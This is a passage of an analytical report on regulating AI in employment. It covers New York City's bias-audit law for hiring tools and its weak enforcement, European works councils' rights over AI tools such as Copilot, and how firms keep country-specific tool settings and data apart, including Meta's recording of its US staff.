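The employer must post the audit summary in the employment section of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. A clearly labelled link to another site is enough, so several employers can link to a vendor's page. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The employer can put it in the job advert, send it by post or email, or publish it once on the careers page for all jobs. The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation, if one is available. The rules don't require employers to offer a different process, although some summaries of the law describe this as a right to opt out.

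Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so a single violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500. The maximum could be much higher, because the law doesn't specify whether each tool, job advert or applicant counts as a separate violation. Applicants can complain to the city but can't sue under this law.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find these documents. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. Most of the employers came from a list of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked their findings.

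Only 18 of the employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding either. Some employers had put the documents in their website's footer or among privacy notices and diversity statements.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no covered tool, or may have judged correctly that its tool falls outside the law. One with no visible notice may have emailed it to candidates. The students may also not have looked where the audit or notice was posted. But an employer may also be in breach because it hasn't heard of the law, is using the tool while it looks for an auditor, or has decided not to publish an unfavourable audit. The public can't tell whether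 a missing document is a breach, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The researchers can therefore report how many employers visibly complied but not what share of covered employers did. Nobody knows how many New York employers use tools that meet the definition. Surveys suggest that hiring software is very common, which makes 18 look low, but they don't measure how much weight recruiters give its scores.

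### What auditors said about their clients

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other people working with the law between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors approved of the law's purpose but thought it worked badly, and several blamed the discretion it gives employers. One said the "first hurdle" for many auditors was that clients asked whether an audit was a good use of resources. The researchers conclude that most companies considered their tools exempt, but they base this on what auditors heard from clients and potential clients, not on a count of companies.

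Firms that wanted an audit often struggled to get the data, because the law binds the employer but the vendor usually holds the records. Some auditors said confidentiality agreements between employer and vendor were an obstacle, and one reported having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". An employer that expects to need an audit should secure access to the data in its contract before buying the tool.

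The interviews also cast doubt on the quality of some published figures. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that gave the best results, because the city gave almost no guidance on sampling. Auditors reported that inferring race and sex from names continued despite the ban. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are.

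Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report similar difficulties with data requirements and reliability. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that built software to automate the city's tests, so they have a commercial interest in better audits.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. Those organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of it may fall outside the law.

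Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits they collected had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, whereas Wright and colleagues had found only 9 such ratios among 386 (2.3%). The gap is smaller than it looks because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits with all 23 ratios would contain at least one. The later collection also covers an additional year of audits.

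Missing information limits what readers can learn from these ratios. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. In the Manhattan example, suppose another 100 people had applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected all of them, the women's selection rate would be 66 ÷ 400, or 16.5%. If it selected all of them, the rate would be 166 ÷ 400, or 41.5%. The men's rate would still be 30%, so the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.38.

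Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like this for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

About three quarters of the reports used historical data, and 16% used test data. Some of the test data could not show whether a tool was biased. One audit gave imaginary applicants random scores, and another used data in which the tool selected every group at the same rate.

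The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue seem to include some results from the same analyses. The rules allow employers to share an audit, but a Pfizer applicant can't tell from pooled results how the tool treated people who applied to Pfizer.

Few employers made their audits easy to follow over time. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found 2024 versions of only 13. The employers or vendors behind the other 12 may have stopped using the tool, decided it was exempt, or let the audit lapse. Some firms replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which made changes harder to trace.

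### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement since

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff called the enforcement "ineffective". City officials had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

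The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems among the 32 companies, and one company can have several, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. According to DLA Piper, all 32 had posted audits. If so, the check couldn't have covered the much larger group of employers that had posted nothing.

The complaints system didn't reach that group either. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in the two years. Even with a working helpline, most applicants wouldn't know a tool had scored them unless the employer sent the notice, so the employers that ignored the law most completely were the least likely to draw complaints.

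The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, direct complaints properly, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help with exempt tools too, because an inspector who watches recruiters work can see whether they read the applications with low scores. DLA Piper and DCI Consulting both told employers to expect tougher enforcement, DCI in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both firms sell services to employers worried about the law, and DCI produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

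Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes a department that has become more active in 2026. Under other laws, it announced a settlement of more than $5 million with food-delivery platforms over minimum pay and won a judgment against an employment agency that included more than $2.2 million in penalties. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 in 2025, and no penalty under it seems to have become public since. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favours free markets, was still writing about the law's "enforcement gaps".

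The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study could provide evidence on promotion and management as well as hiring.

### How employers responded

The best direct evidence of how employers reacted comes from a follow-up by Wright and colleagues. They wrote to the employers in their sample to check whether they had missed anything, and 26 employers completed a short survey. The table combines those answers with what auditors and other researchers reported.

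| Response | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the tool out of scope | 23 of the 26 employers said the law didn't apply to them; auditors heard the same from clients | Some of the 23 may use no such tool |
| Switch the tool off for city jobs | One of the 26 employers | The employer's own account, which nobody checked |
| Audit the tool for New York only | No count | Most audits don't say which jobs they cover |
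| Audit the tool for all applicants | Pooled audits, vendors' own audits, and four audits from employers listing no city jobs | Wider data doesn't mean that applicants elsewhere gain any rights |
| Commission an audit but don't publish it | Auditors' accounts; one audit that an employer removed | Auditors didn't name the clients |

The best-documented response was to declare the tool exempt. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered, and others told applicants that they didn't rely solely on automated tools. Not relying solely on a tool isn't enough to exempt it, because the tool can still count for more than any other criterion. It can be hard to tell a lawful exemption from one claimed for convenience, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

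An employer that claims the exemption should check whether its recruiters' behaviour supports the claim. The example firm interviewed 186 of its 700 Manhattan applicants. If 180 of those interviewed were among the 186 highest scorers, it would be hard to defend the claim that the score was a minor factor. This wouldn't prove that recruiters relied on the score, since a good tool and a careful recruiter may favour the same people. But the firm would need other evidence, such as interview notes or records of time spent on applications with low scores.

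The exemption also has limited value for a firm that hires elsewhere. Colorado's rules presume that a score influenced the decision if the recruiter saw it before deciding, so from January 2027 the same recruiters using the same scores could be exempt from New York's law but covered by Colorado's. Records showing that recruiters gave more weight to other evidence would help in both places. A firm should also keep its statements consistent. If it tells New York that scores hardly matter but tells its board that scoring has cut recruiters' reading time by 80%, a claimant's lawyer could use the second statement to challenge the first.

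Switching the tool off for New York jobs is the clearest example of separate versions. One employer reported doing this to comply with the law while using such tools more widely. The audit duty depends on the job's location, so a firm doing this would have to switch off scoring for everyone who applies to its Manhattan office, including people in New Jersey. It could still score a Queens resident who applies for a job in Newark.

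Whether switching off the tool saves money depends mostly on the number of applicants. In an invented example, an audit, its publication and the notices cost $25,000 a year, and a recruiter paid $40 an hour takes six minutes to read an application. Reading by hand then costs $4 per application, so switching off the tool is cheaper below 6,250 applications a year. This comparison leaves out the effect on applicants. They may prefer a human reader, but the law doesn't require employers to measure human bias, so nobody would know whether they had a fairer chance.

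Whether employers audited for New York only or for everyone is harder to observe. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the jobs covered in 62% of the audits, and nobody has counted how many used only New York data. Many firms may not have made a deliberate choice, because the vendor arranged one audit for all its customers. A shared audit gives an American employer a single testing standard cheaply, but the employer learns little from it about its own results.

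Vendors also commissioned audits, though the law doesn't require them to. Five of the 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found in the law's early months came from vendors. An audit can help a vendor sell its product anywhere, so audits can spread this way without depending on employers or the threat of a fine.

Four of the 124 employers that were advertising no city jobs had posted audits, and one had posted a notice. This is the best evidence that firms extended the law's requirements beyond the city, but it is weak. The students checked each employer's vacancies only once, so a firm with no city jobs in early November may have had some in September, and the law requires firms to keep the audit summary online for six months after the tool's last use. People in Ohio or Manila can read a notice on a careers page simply because the page is public. Wright and colleagues didn't ask whether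 firms let applicants elsewhere use any procedure the notice described.

None of the researchers describes a firm that extended the audit to applicants in another country, but none was looking for one. European restrictions on race data would have made the full audit difficult in Berlin. A firm could have extended the comparison of men and women much more easily, but the published audits don't show whether any did.

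The law forbids withholding an audit, yet auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't reply when Wright and colleagues asked. Unfavourable audits may therefore be missing from the public collection, which would make the tools look fairer than they are.

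The penalties help explain why a firm might hide a low ratio. Publishing it gives evidence to people who might sue for discrimination, while hiding it risks a fine that the city has rarely, if ever, imposed. Federal regulators have probably been less of a threat since April 2025, when a presidential order told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes rather than intent, but applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

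A firm that wants to know its results before deciding what to do can have outside lawyers commission the review so that legal privilege may protect the findings, as DLA Piper suggests for existing audits. This protects the firm more than its applicants. If the review finds an impact ratio of 0.73 for women in Manhattan, the firm still has to decide whether to keep using the tool there and find out whether the same model ranks women the same way in its other offices.

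## Negotiating an AI tool country by country

Under New York City's law, an employer can decide for itself that a tool is exempt, and few applicants will find out. A works council is harder to ignore, because its members work for the firm, notice new software and can go to court to stop it. Councils' powers differ between countries, so a company that plans one launch date for a tool can end up negotiating separately, and launching on a separate date, in each country that has councils.

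### Agreement, consent or an opinion

A German works council's right to withhold agreement is called co-determination. In *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a toolkit for heads of HR, Brenscheidt (2026) calls this right a veto and contrasts Germany with France and Britain, where the employer must inform and consult but can overrule an objection. German staff can elect a council in any establishment with five or more employees, though many small firms have none.

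A French employer with at least 50 staff must consult its council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), before it introduces new technology or makes an important change to working conditions. Once the council has given its opinion, the employer may proceed even if that opinion is negative. Consultation can delay a launch by one month, or two if the council appoints an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*.

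Dutch law falls between the two. An employer needs the council's consent for rules on handling employees' data and for systems suitable for monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance, but a court can authorise the plan if the council refuses unreasonably.

| Country | What the employer needs | If the council objects | If the employer skips the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Agreement | A conciliation board decides | A court can stop the tool |
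| Netherlands | Consent | A court can authorise the plan if the refusal is unreasonable or the firm has compelling reasons | The council can void the decision by objecting within a month |
| France | An opinion | The employer may proceed | A court can suspend the tool until the consultation ends |

No single body can agree to an AI tool for the whole EU. Large corporate groups may have a European works council, but it only has the right to be informed and consulted on cross-border matters and can't agree to a tool on behalf of a German works council.

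The German right covers far more software than its wording suggests. The statute refers to technical equipment "intended" to monitor staff, but the courts ask only whether the equipment is objectively suitable for monitoring, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide by Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues (2026) for the German digital industry association Bitkom. An assistant that only drafts emails can therefore need the council's agreement if the employer can see who used it and when.

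### The German procedure

Suppose the example firm wants to give all 40,000 staff an assistant that summarises customers' calls and team meetings. The German subsidiary must first inform its works council. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist, puts this duty at the planning stage, before the firm has made its final decisions. If head office signs a worldwide contract before telling the German subsidiary, the subsidiary has probably already broken the law. The subsidiary must explain how the assistant works and how it will affect staff, and hand over any existing documents, but need not write new ones. From December 2027 the AI Act will add a separate duty to inform workers' representatives before the firm uses a high-risk system.

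The council may bring in an expert. For most subjects it has to show that it needs one, but for AI the law assumes it does. The two sides still have to agree on the person, the scope of the work and the cost, and if they can't, the council can ask the labour court for a decision that replaces the employer's consent.

The negotiation then usually focuses on what the system records about individuals, who can see those records and what managers may do with them. Councils often also ask for deletion periods or a say in where the firm stores the data. The regional labour court of Hesse ruled in December 2024 that data protection as such does not fall under the co-determination right over monitoring technology. A council can ask for terms on deletion and storage in exchange for agreeing to others, but it can't force the employer to accept them.

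A company with several German sites doesn't always have to negotiate at each one. In 2022 the Federal Labour Court held that introducing Microsoft Office 365 across a company was a matter for the company-wide works council, because the employer could monitor use centrally. The same reasoning would probably apply to the example firm's assistant.

If the two sides agree, they sign a works agreement, a written contract that binds the employer and applies directly to every employee it covers. Ending one usually takes three months' notice, and its terms on matters of co-determination continue until a new agreement replaces them. Breaking one can also cost the employer money. A German employer that was testing the HR software Workday sent its American parent more employee data than the works agreement allowed, including salaries and tax numbers. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to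 an employee who sued. The sum was small, but other employees in the same position could make the same claim.

If the employer and the council can't agree, either side can call in a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair who votes only to break a tie. The board's decision replaces the agreement and can let the tool go ahead on conditions the council opposed, so Brenscheidt's word "veto" is slightly too strong. The council can reliably obtain a delay and a hearing before a neutral chair, and that prospect gives the employer a reason to make concessions early.

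An employer that launches without the works council's agreement risks an injunction. According to Covington, a labour court can stop a launch or suspend a system already in use, and may rule that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it. An employer with no works council at launch is only temporarily safe, because a council elected later can claim its rights over existing systems.

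In practice, only a fraction of German establishments have agreed rules on AI, according to an annotated model agreement from RUB/IGM, the joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union IG Metall. The office promotes such agreements, but Gehrmann and colleagues, writing for employers, also list having no structured rules as one approach firms take.

Employers want the co-determination procedure changed, complaining that it is too slow and sometimes goes too far, Rhein-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported in September. IG Metall replied that works councils' rights need strengthening, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026). The governing coalition has asked both sides for proposals. By December, the two sides had agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf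 Mitbestimmung* (2026).

### The Hamburg ChatGPT case

The best-known German ruling on generative AI favoured the employer. According to the lawyers Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the works council of a global medical technology manufacturer asked the Hamburg labour court in January 2024 to make the firm block ChatGPT. The firm had published intranet guidelines that let staff use such tools for work voluntarily, through a web browser and private accounts they paid for themselves.

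The court refused the injunction. An article by two Littler lawyers, republished by the HR association SHRM, sets out the reasoning:

- The guidelines concerned how staff do their work, not their conduct at the workplace, so the council had no co-determination right over them.
- The employer couldn't monitor private accounts, so ChatGPT was not monitoring equipment.
- The browser did record visits to the site, but the two sides already had an agreement on browsers.
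- The council had shown no specific danger to health.

The court added that the employer still had to inform and consult the council about AI, but said that a breach of that duty doesn't justify an injunction.

The ruling is narrow. Most large employers would buy company accounts, which give them usage records, so they could no longer argue that they cannot monitor staff. With private accounts, staff may paste customers' claims into a service with which the employer has no contract, which an insurer's claims processor could hardly accept. The part of the ruling about guidelines is also less settled than it sounds, since Covington advises employers to expect co-determination where they set clear rules on how to use AI.

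### French courts and pilot phases

French works councils can't veto an AI tool, but since 2025 several judges have suspended tools because the employer hadn't consulted the council properly. Most of the disputes have been about when a pilot becomes a launch.

In the first, an employer in Nanterre argued that it didn't need to wait for the council's opinion because it was only testing the applications. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a legal journal, reports that the judge suspended them in February 2025 until the consultation ended. According to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, a law firm commentary, some had been in use for several months, which the judge considered more than an experiment. In July 2025 a court in Créteil suspended generative AI tools at two publishing subsidiaries of Infopro Digital. The journalists' union SNJ celebrated the result in *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement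 de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, quoting the court's view that such tools were likely to affect working conditions in the press.

A case about HR software is closer to the example firm's situation. CS Group France wanted to replace a program some staff used to record their skills with two new products, Cornerstone Skills and Napta. The old program already used AI, and the new ones did little more. In January 2026, the judge still required a consultation because the firm was extending the tools to all staff and would use their data in annual reviews, according to CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*. A firm therefore can't rely on arguing that it is only upgrading an existing tool.

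In that case, skipping the consultation probably delayed the company longer than holding it would have. According to the order of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026), the council asked for a consultation on 17 September 2025, and the company suspended both products while it waited for the ruling. The ruling came more than four months after the request, and the consultation still had to follow. Consulting in September would probably have taken two months at most.

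Two Paris rulings favoured employers. In September 2025 a judge held that an employer didn't have to consult its works council on a new version of an HR chatbot that neither changed the technology nor added functions likely to affect staff. In February 2026 another judge held the same for a four-month, voluntary trial of Microsoft's Copilot. The firm had not yet decided to adopt it, and the council's fears about lost jobs and more intense work were hypothetical, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*. CMS still advises employers to tell the council about a trial beforehand, since the council is then less likely to demand a full consultation.

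These are all urgent orders from first-instance judges, so a higher court could still rule differently. For now, piloting an AI tool in France is fairly safe if the pilot is short and voluntary, has a fixed end date and does not affect annual reviews.

### Microsoft's rollout of Copilot to its own staff

Microsoft had to deal with all three kinds of council when it gave its AI assistant, Copilot, to its own employees. This account comes from Microsoft's own article, which also promotes the product (Microsoft, 2024).

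The company's IT organisation had approached its councils in an improvised and inconsistent way. Irina Chemerys, a programme manager there, proposed a single request form and a single platform through which councils in every country would deal with the IT, product, legal and HR teams. Councils in smaller countries could then draw on the work of those in larger ones. Every council received the same information through the form but still made its own decision.

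The German council initially resisted. It objected that Copilot's responses could amount to judging individuals, or draw conclusions about them without supporting data. For example, Copilot might summarise a meeting and rank the participants' performance if someone asked. The council also worried about invented information and wanted people to make the final decisions. Its chairman, Carsten Schleicher, says the council wasn't against AI and that "we want to address the potential impact of a tool".

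The council eventually agreed to what Microsoft calls conditional tolerance. Staff could use Copilot with restrictions while the council continued to review it, and the council could still seek to block features. Some council members were among the first users and raised questions in regular meetings. Microsoft passed their comments to its engineers.

In France, a consultation normally requires the employer to supply all the details, but Microsoft didn't yet know what Copilot's effects would be. It asked the councils to nominate members for a new technology committee, which met weekly to examine and test new tools. The final consultations took place in February 2024, and the council approved. Other countries followed quickly. The Dutch council took the longest to review the effects on its own staff and was the last to agree.

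Microsoft says the councils' comments led to product improvements for all its customers. If so, an objection from employee representatives in Germany also changed what an office worker in Manila could ask Copilot about colleagues. But Microsoft doesn't name the restrictions or the features that changed, so outsiders can't check how much the product changed. It also doesn't say how long the German talks lasted. Schleicher's comments appear only in the company's article, which would be unlikely to feature an employee representative who was unhappy with the outcome.

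Microsoft's councils were negotiating with the company that writes the software, which councils at most other employers could not do. The example firm's German council can ask its employer to switch off a ranking function, but the employer can only pass the request to the vendor.

The union IG Metall, which has about 2,500 employees, took a similar route with less at stake commercially. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, it let staff try AI tools in a protected setting and then used that experience to draw up binding agreements that allow more use of AI in some areas and prohibit it in others. A union has obvious reasons to treat its own staff's representatives well, so its case is weak evidence of how a reluctant employer would behave. In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the German union federation DGB describes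 the introduction of AI in German workplaces as often problematic and calls for new rules on co-determination. The French disputes also went to court because the two sides had not found anything like conditional tolerance.

### One agreement per tool or per category

Gehrmann and colleagues describe three options for a German employer. It can negotiate each system as it is introduced, add AI clauses to an existing IT agreement, or sign a separate framework agreement on AI. Neither the employer nor the works council can be forced into a framework agreement, so the choice depends on how well the two sides get on.

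Brenscheidt recommends a master agreement with short additions for particular systems. The agreement should define categories of use, such as decision support, automation, text generation and profiling, and set different duties for each, because the firm will replace any named product within about 18 months. For the example firm, the call summaries might need only a ban on individual reports from the usage logs, while the applicant ranking would need a person to review each rejection. Brenscheidt also suggests that managers write down their reasons when they accept an AI performance rating unchanged, which is sensible because the main concern is ratings accepted without examination.

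A category agreement also needs a rule for updates. Brenscheidt separates material changes, which reopen the negotiation, from minor ones, which need only notice and a fixed review period. Retraining the model to handle Polish is a minor change, but adding a score for each speaker to the summaries is material because it moves the tool into another category. Vendors may not announce such changes clearly, so someone at the firm has to read the release notes.

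Some councils will prefer to sign a separate agreement for each tool, because they can then decide on each one individually. But the employer can end up conceding more than it expects. If the IT department promises to delete logs after 30 days, HR after 90 and the claims department after 180, the council will ask for 30 everywhere. Brenscheidt warns that a company can lock itself into its most restrictive terms this way, and advises using one negotiating team for all tools.

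### Waiting for Germany or starting elsewhere

A firm can delay its launch everywhere until the slowest council has agreed, or start where no council has a say. Suppose the example firm's assistant is worth €5 a month per worker and the German agreement takes eight months. Waiting would cost the firm €1.36 million for the 34,000 workers outside Germany (34,000 × €5 × 8), so most firms would start outside Germany.

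That has drawbacks too. By the time the German council gets its first briefing, the firm may have signed the contract and fixed the settings, and the council can reasonably object that nothing is left to negotiate. The German team leaders who supervise handlers in Manila would also need the assistant from the first day, but if it records how they use it, the firm can't give them access without the council's agreement. The firm would then have to leave those 300 handlers out of the first wave or have managers in Manila read the summaries instead.

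A firm can avoid much of this by starting the talks early and launching late in Germany. Brenscheidt advises involving labour relations before the firm decides to buy, and reports that negotiations are shorter at companies that brief their councils on AI before any specific system comes up. The firm can then add what the council wants to the contract, such as a way to turn off individual reports, while the vendor still wants the sale.

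Another option is conditional tolerance, in which the council lets the firm use the tool on set terms without an agreement. The firm should put in writing which functions are switched off, who may see the logs, when the arrangement ends, and that the council keeps all its rights. Without an end date, the tool can stay in use permanently with no agreement, and the council could then ask a court to stop it when thousands of people depend on it.

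### Switching a feature off locally or dropping it everywhere

Microsoft's office-location feature for Teams, its workplace chat and meeting software, leaves the choice to employers. When a laptop joins the office Wi-Fi, Teams can update the worker's location to the right building. Microsoft (2025) announced the feature to administrators in May 2025. During 2026, it postponed the start from March to April, then to June. Microsoft attributed one delay to design changes, while Windows Latest's *Microsoft Teams will auto-detect when you're at the office via Wi-Fi* (2026) attributes it to a backlash over privacy.

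The feature is off by default, though Microsoft recommends turning it on. Employers that do can choose "Inform", which switches it on and lets workers opt out, or "Ask", which requests their permission first. Microsoft's *Configure auto-detect work location* says employers can also apply different settings to different groups of staff, "for example, based on geography". *Auto-Updating Teams Work Location is Not Employee Monitoring* (2025), from the specialist site Office 365 for IT Pros, recommends assigning the feature only to chosen users. The example firm could therefore leave it off in Germany, use "Ask" in New York and use "Inform" in India without the vendor's help.

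This makes a German objection easy to satisfy and easy to confine to Germany. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's workplace check-in via Wi-Fi tracks who's in the office* reports that labour and privacy groups object to the employer, rather than the worker, switching the feature on. A worker in Bangalore can refuse the permission on the laptop, and the employer's settings can't override that. But Windows Latest points out that a company could still make the feature compulsory through an ordinary workplace rule. In Germany, the works council would have a say over such a rule.

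Accenture seems to vary its AI-use requirements by country. In February 2026 the consulting firm began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and told them that promotion to leadership would require regular use. *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, says staff in 12 European countries are exempt but gives no reason. Works councils and data-protection law are plausible reasons, but they would not explain why Accenture also exempted its US federal contracts division, which has neither.

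These cases suggest that a local objection is most likely to become a global standard if the vendor changes the product itself, as Microsoft says it did with Copilot, if the software has no setting for separate groups, or if the feature is worth little to the firm anywhere. The objection is likely to stay local if the setting exists and managers elsewhere want the feature, as Accenture's managers evidently did. The location of head office probably matters as well. *VW rollt Copilot an über 330.000 Mitarbeiter aus* (Becker, 2026) reports that Volkswagen, whose home council is in Germany, has given Copilot to more than 330,000 employees across the group. A group like that has to settle terms at home before it can launch at scale, and may find it simplest to use the same settings abroad. A company run from New York negotiates with the German council after its settings are already in place, and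 has more reason to treat the council's terms as an exception.

Turning a feature off for users in one country may also fail to protect the workers there. Suppose the example firm's assistant can rank the people in a meeting, and the firm turns this off for users in Germany. A manager in Manila who runs a call with four Berlin handlers could still ask for the ranking. The setting would have to depend on who is in the meeting rather than who is asking. If the vendor doesn't offer that, the German council has a good argument for turning the ranking off for everyone.

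## Keeping separate versions apart

A firm that switches a feature off in one country has to keep it off for the people there even when colleagues abroad write to them, manage them or open their files. Employers do this with settings, rules that assign each application to a particular process, separate databases, limits on who can open a record, and terms in vendors' contracts. Most need several of these because each has gaps.

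### Settings and routing

HR software usually lets an administrator turn a feature on or off for everyone in one country or everyone employed by one company in the corporate group, and the two don't always match. If a handler works in Berlin under a contract with the Philippine subsidiary, setting features by employer would leave the keystroke module running in a German office. The works council's rights depend on the establishment, so setting features by workplace is safer there. Neither approach works if the HR system has an outdated address.

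A software update can add features that existing settings don't control. Suppose the German works council has agreed to summaries of calls on condition that the firm turns individual reports off, and the vendor then adds a "coaching tips" feature that compares each handler with the team average. The setting for individual reports doesn't control the new feature, so if the vendor turns new features on by default, German staff will have it until somebody notices. A firm can ask for a contract term that keeps new features off by default.

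Recruiting software can also choose a process for each application based on the job's location. The example firm might let the system rank applicants freely for jobs in Bangalore, use only the audited version for jobs in Manhattan, and show no ranking to recruiters hiring for jobs in Berlin.

Routing by job goes wrong when an application moves. Suppose the firm is trying out a newer version of the ranking tool in Newark, where it needs no bias audit, and the tool scores an applicant there. If a recruiter then transfers the application to a vacancy in Manhattan and the score goes with it, the firm has used an unaudited score for a New York City job. The system should delete the score on transfer and produce a new one with the audited version. Routing by job also misses duties that depend on where the applicant lives, as Colorado's do.

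### Databases, access and vendors

Some firms keep German employees' records in a database in Frankfurt and everyone else's in Virginia. The German data usually gets out through copies. Head office may receive a nightly export for its reports, or a manager may email a list as a spreadsheet. The GDPR's rules on sending data abroad can also apply when an engineer at the Indian subsidiary logs in to the Frankfurt database to repair a fault, even though the file never leaves Frankfurt.

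Even if a firm keeps its German and American applications in separate databases, German data influences scores in Denver if the vendor trains the ranking model on both. Deleting a German applicant's file afterwards doesn't remove whatever the model learned from it.

Access rules limit who can open which records, for example by showing recruiters only the applicants for their own country. These rules weaken as exceptions pile up. If the example firm grants 30 temporary cross-border permissions a month and forgets to withdraw one in ten, 72 people will have access they shouldn't have after two years. Accounts that programs use to fetch data are riskier, because administrators often give them access to everything so that nothing breaks.

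Vendors can create gaps that the employer can't see. A contract can fix where the vendor stores data, which subcontractors it uses, whether it may train models on the data, and whether the employer may test the system. But if the vendor breaks these terms, the employer is still responsible to the regulator. Matheson's *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) summarises a case in which a regulator fined a fast-food business, partly for failing to supervise the company it had hired to manage work schedules. That company had taken on subcontractors without proper agreements, and a misconfigured server had exposed employees' names, passport numbers and work details.

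Other companies' code inside a work platform can also send data out. In October 2026 noyb, a Vienna-based privacy organisation, alleged that tracking pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran on Outlier, a platform where freelancers train AI systems for the American company Scale AI. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) counts five complaints in four countries. The allegations concern freelancers, but an employer can check its own careers page and staff portal for similar pixels in an afternoon.

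### Meta's recording of its American staff

Meta tried to run a monitoring tool in one country only. In April 2026 it told staff it was installing software on its American employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of work applications and websites. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Meta wanted to use the recordings to teach AI agents to use computers as people do, for example by choosing from dropdown menus. Meta promised to protect sensitive content and to use the data for nothing else.

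Meta's Model Capability Initiative put software on American laptops but not European ones, which in principle made the separation simple. Employees in the programme could not opt out on a company laptop. Carolan (2026), in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, attributes the exclusion of European staff to EU privacy law.

On 29 May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported from internal documents that the tool also collected data from outside the United States. It drew on more than 200 applications and websites. Meta acknowledged in a question-and-answer document for staff that if an American colleague had the tool running while chatting or emailing with someone abroad, "that activity would be captured". Meta also said it would detach the recordings from employees' identities and therefore couldn't look up or delete one person's data, although the GDPR gives people a right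 to deletion in many circumstances.

Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold replied that the software ran only on American employees' devices and focused on how people use computers, not on what their screens show. He said Meta had told staff abroad about the software to be transparent and was committed to obeying the law, but he declined to answer detailed questions about whether it was legal.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at noyb, argued that even limited or indirect capture of European employees' data could break the GDPR. The argument rests on purpose limitation, the GDPR's rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose. Employees write chat messages to do their jobs, and Sardeli considers feeding those messages into an AI model incompatible with that purpose. Sardeli also expected a dispute over whether the collection was merely "incidental" or counted as monitoring.

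The purpose-limitation argument looks strong, since the GDPR has no general exemption for personal data that a firm picks up by accident. Meta's best answer is probably that it doesn't want the messages and removes the link to individuals, but the text of an email often identifies its writer even without a name. No court or regulator seems to have decided the point.

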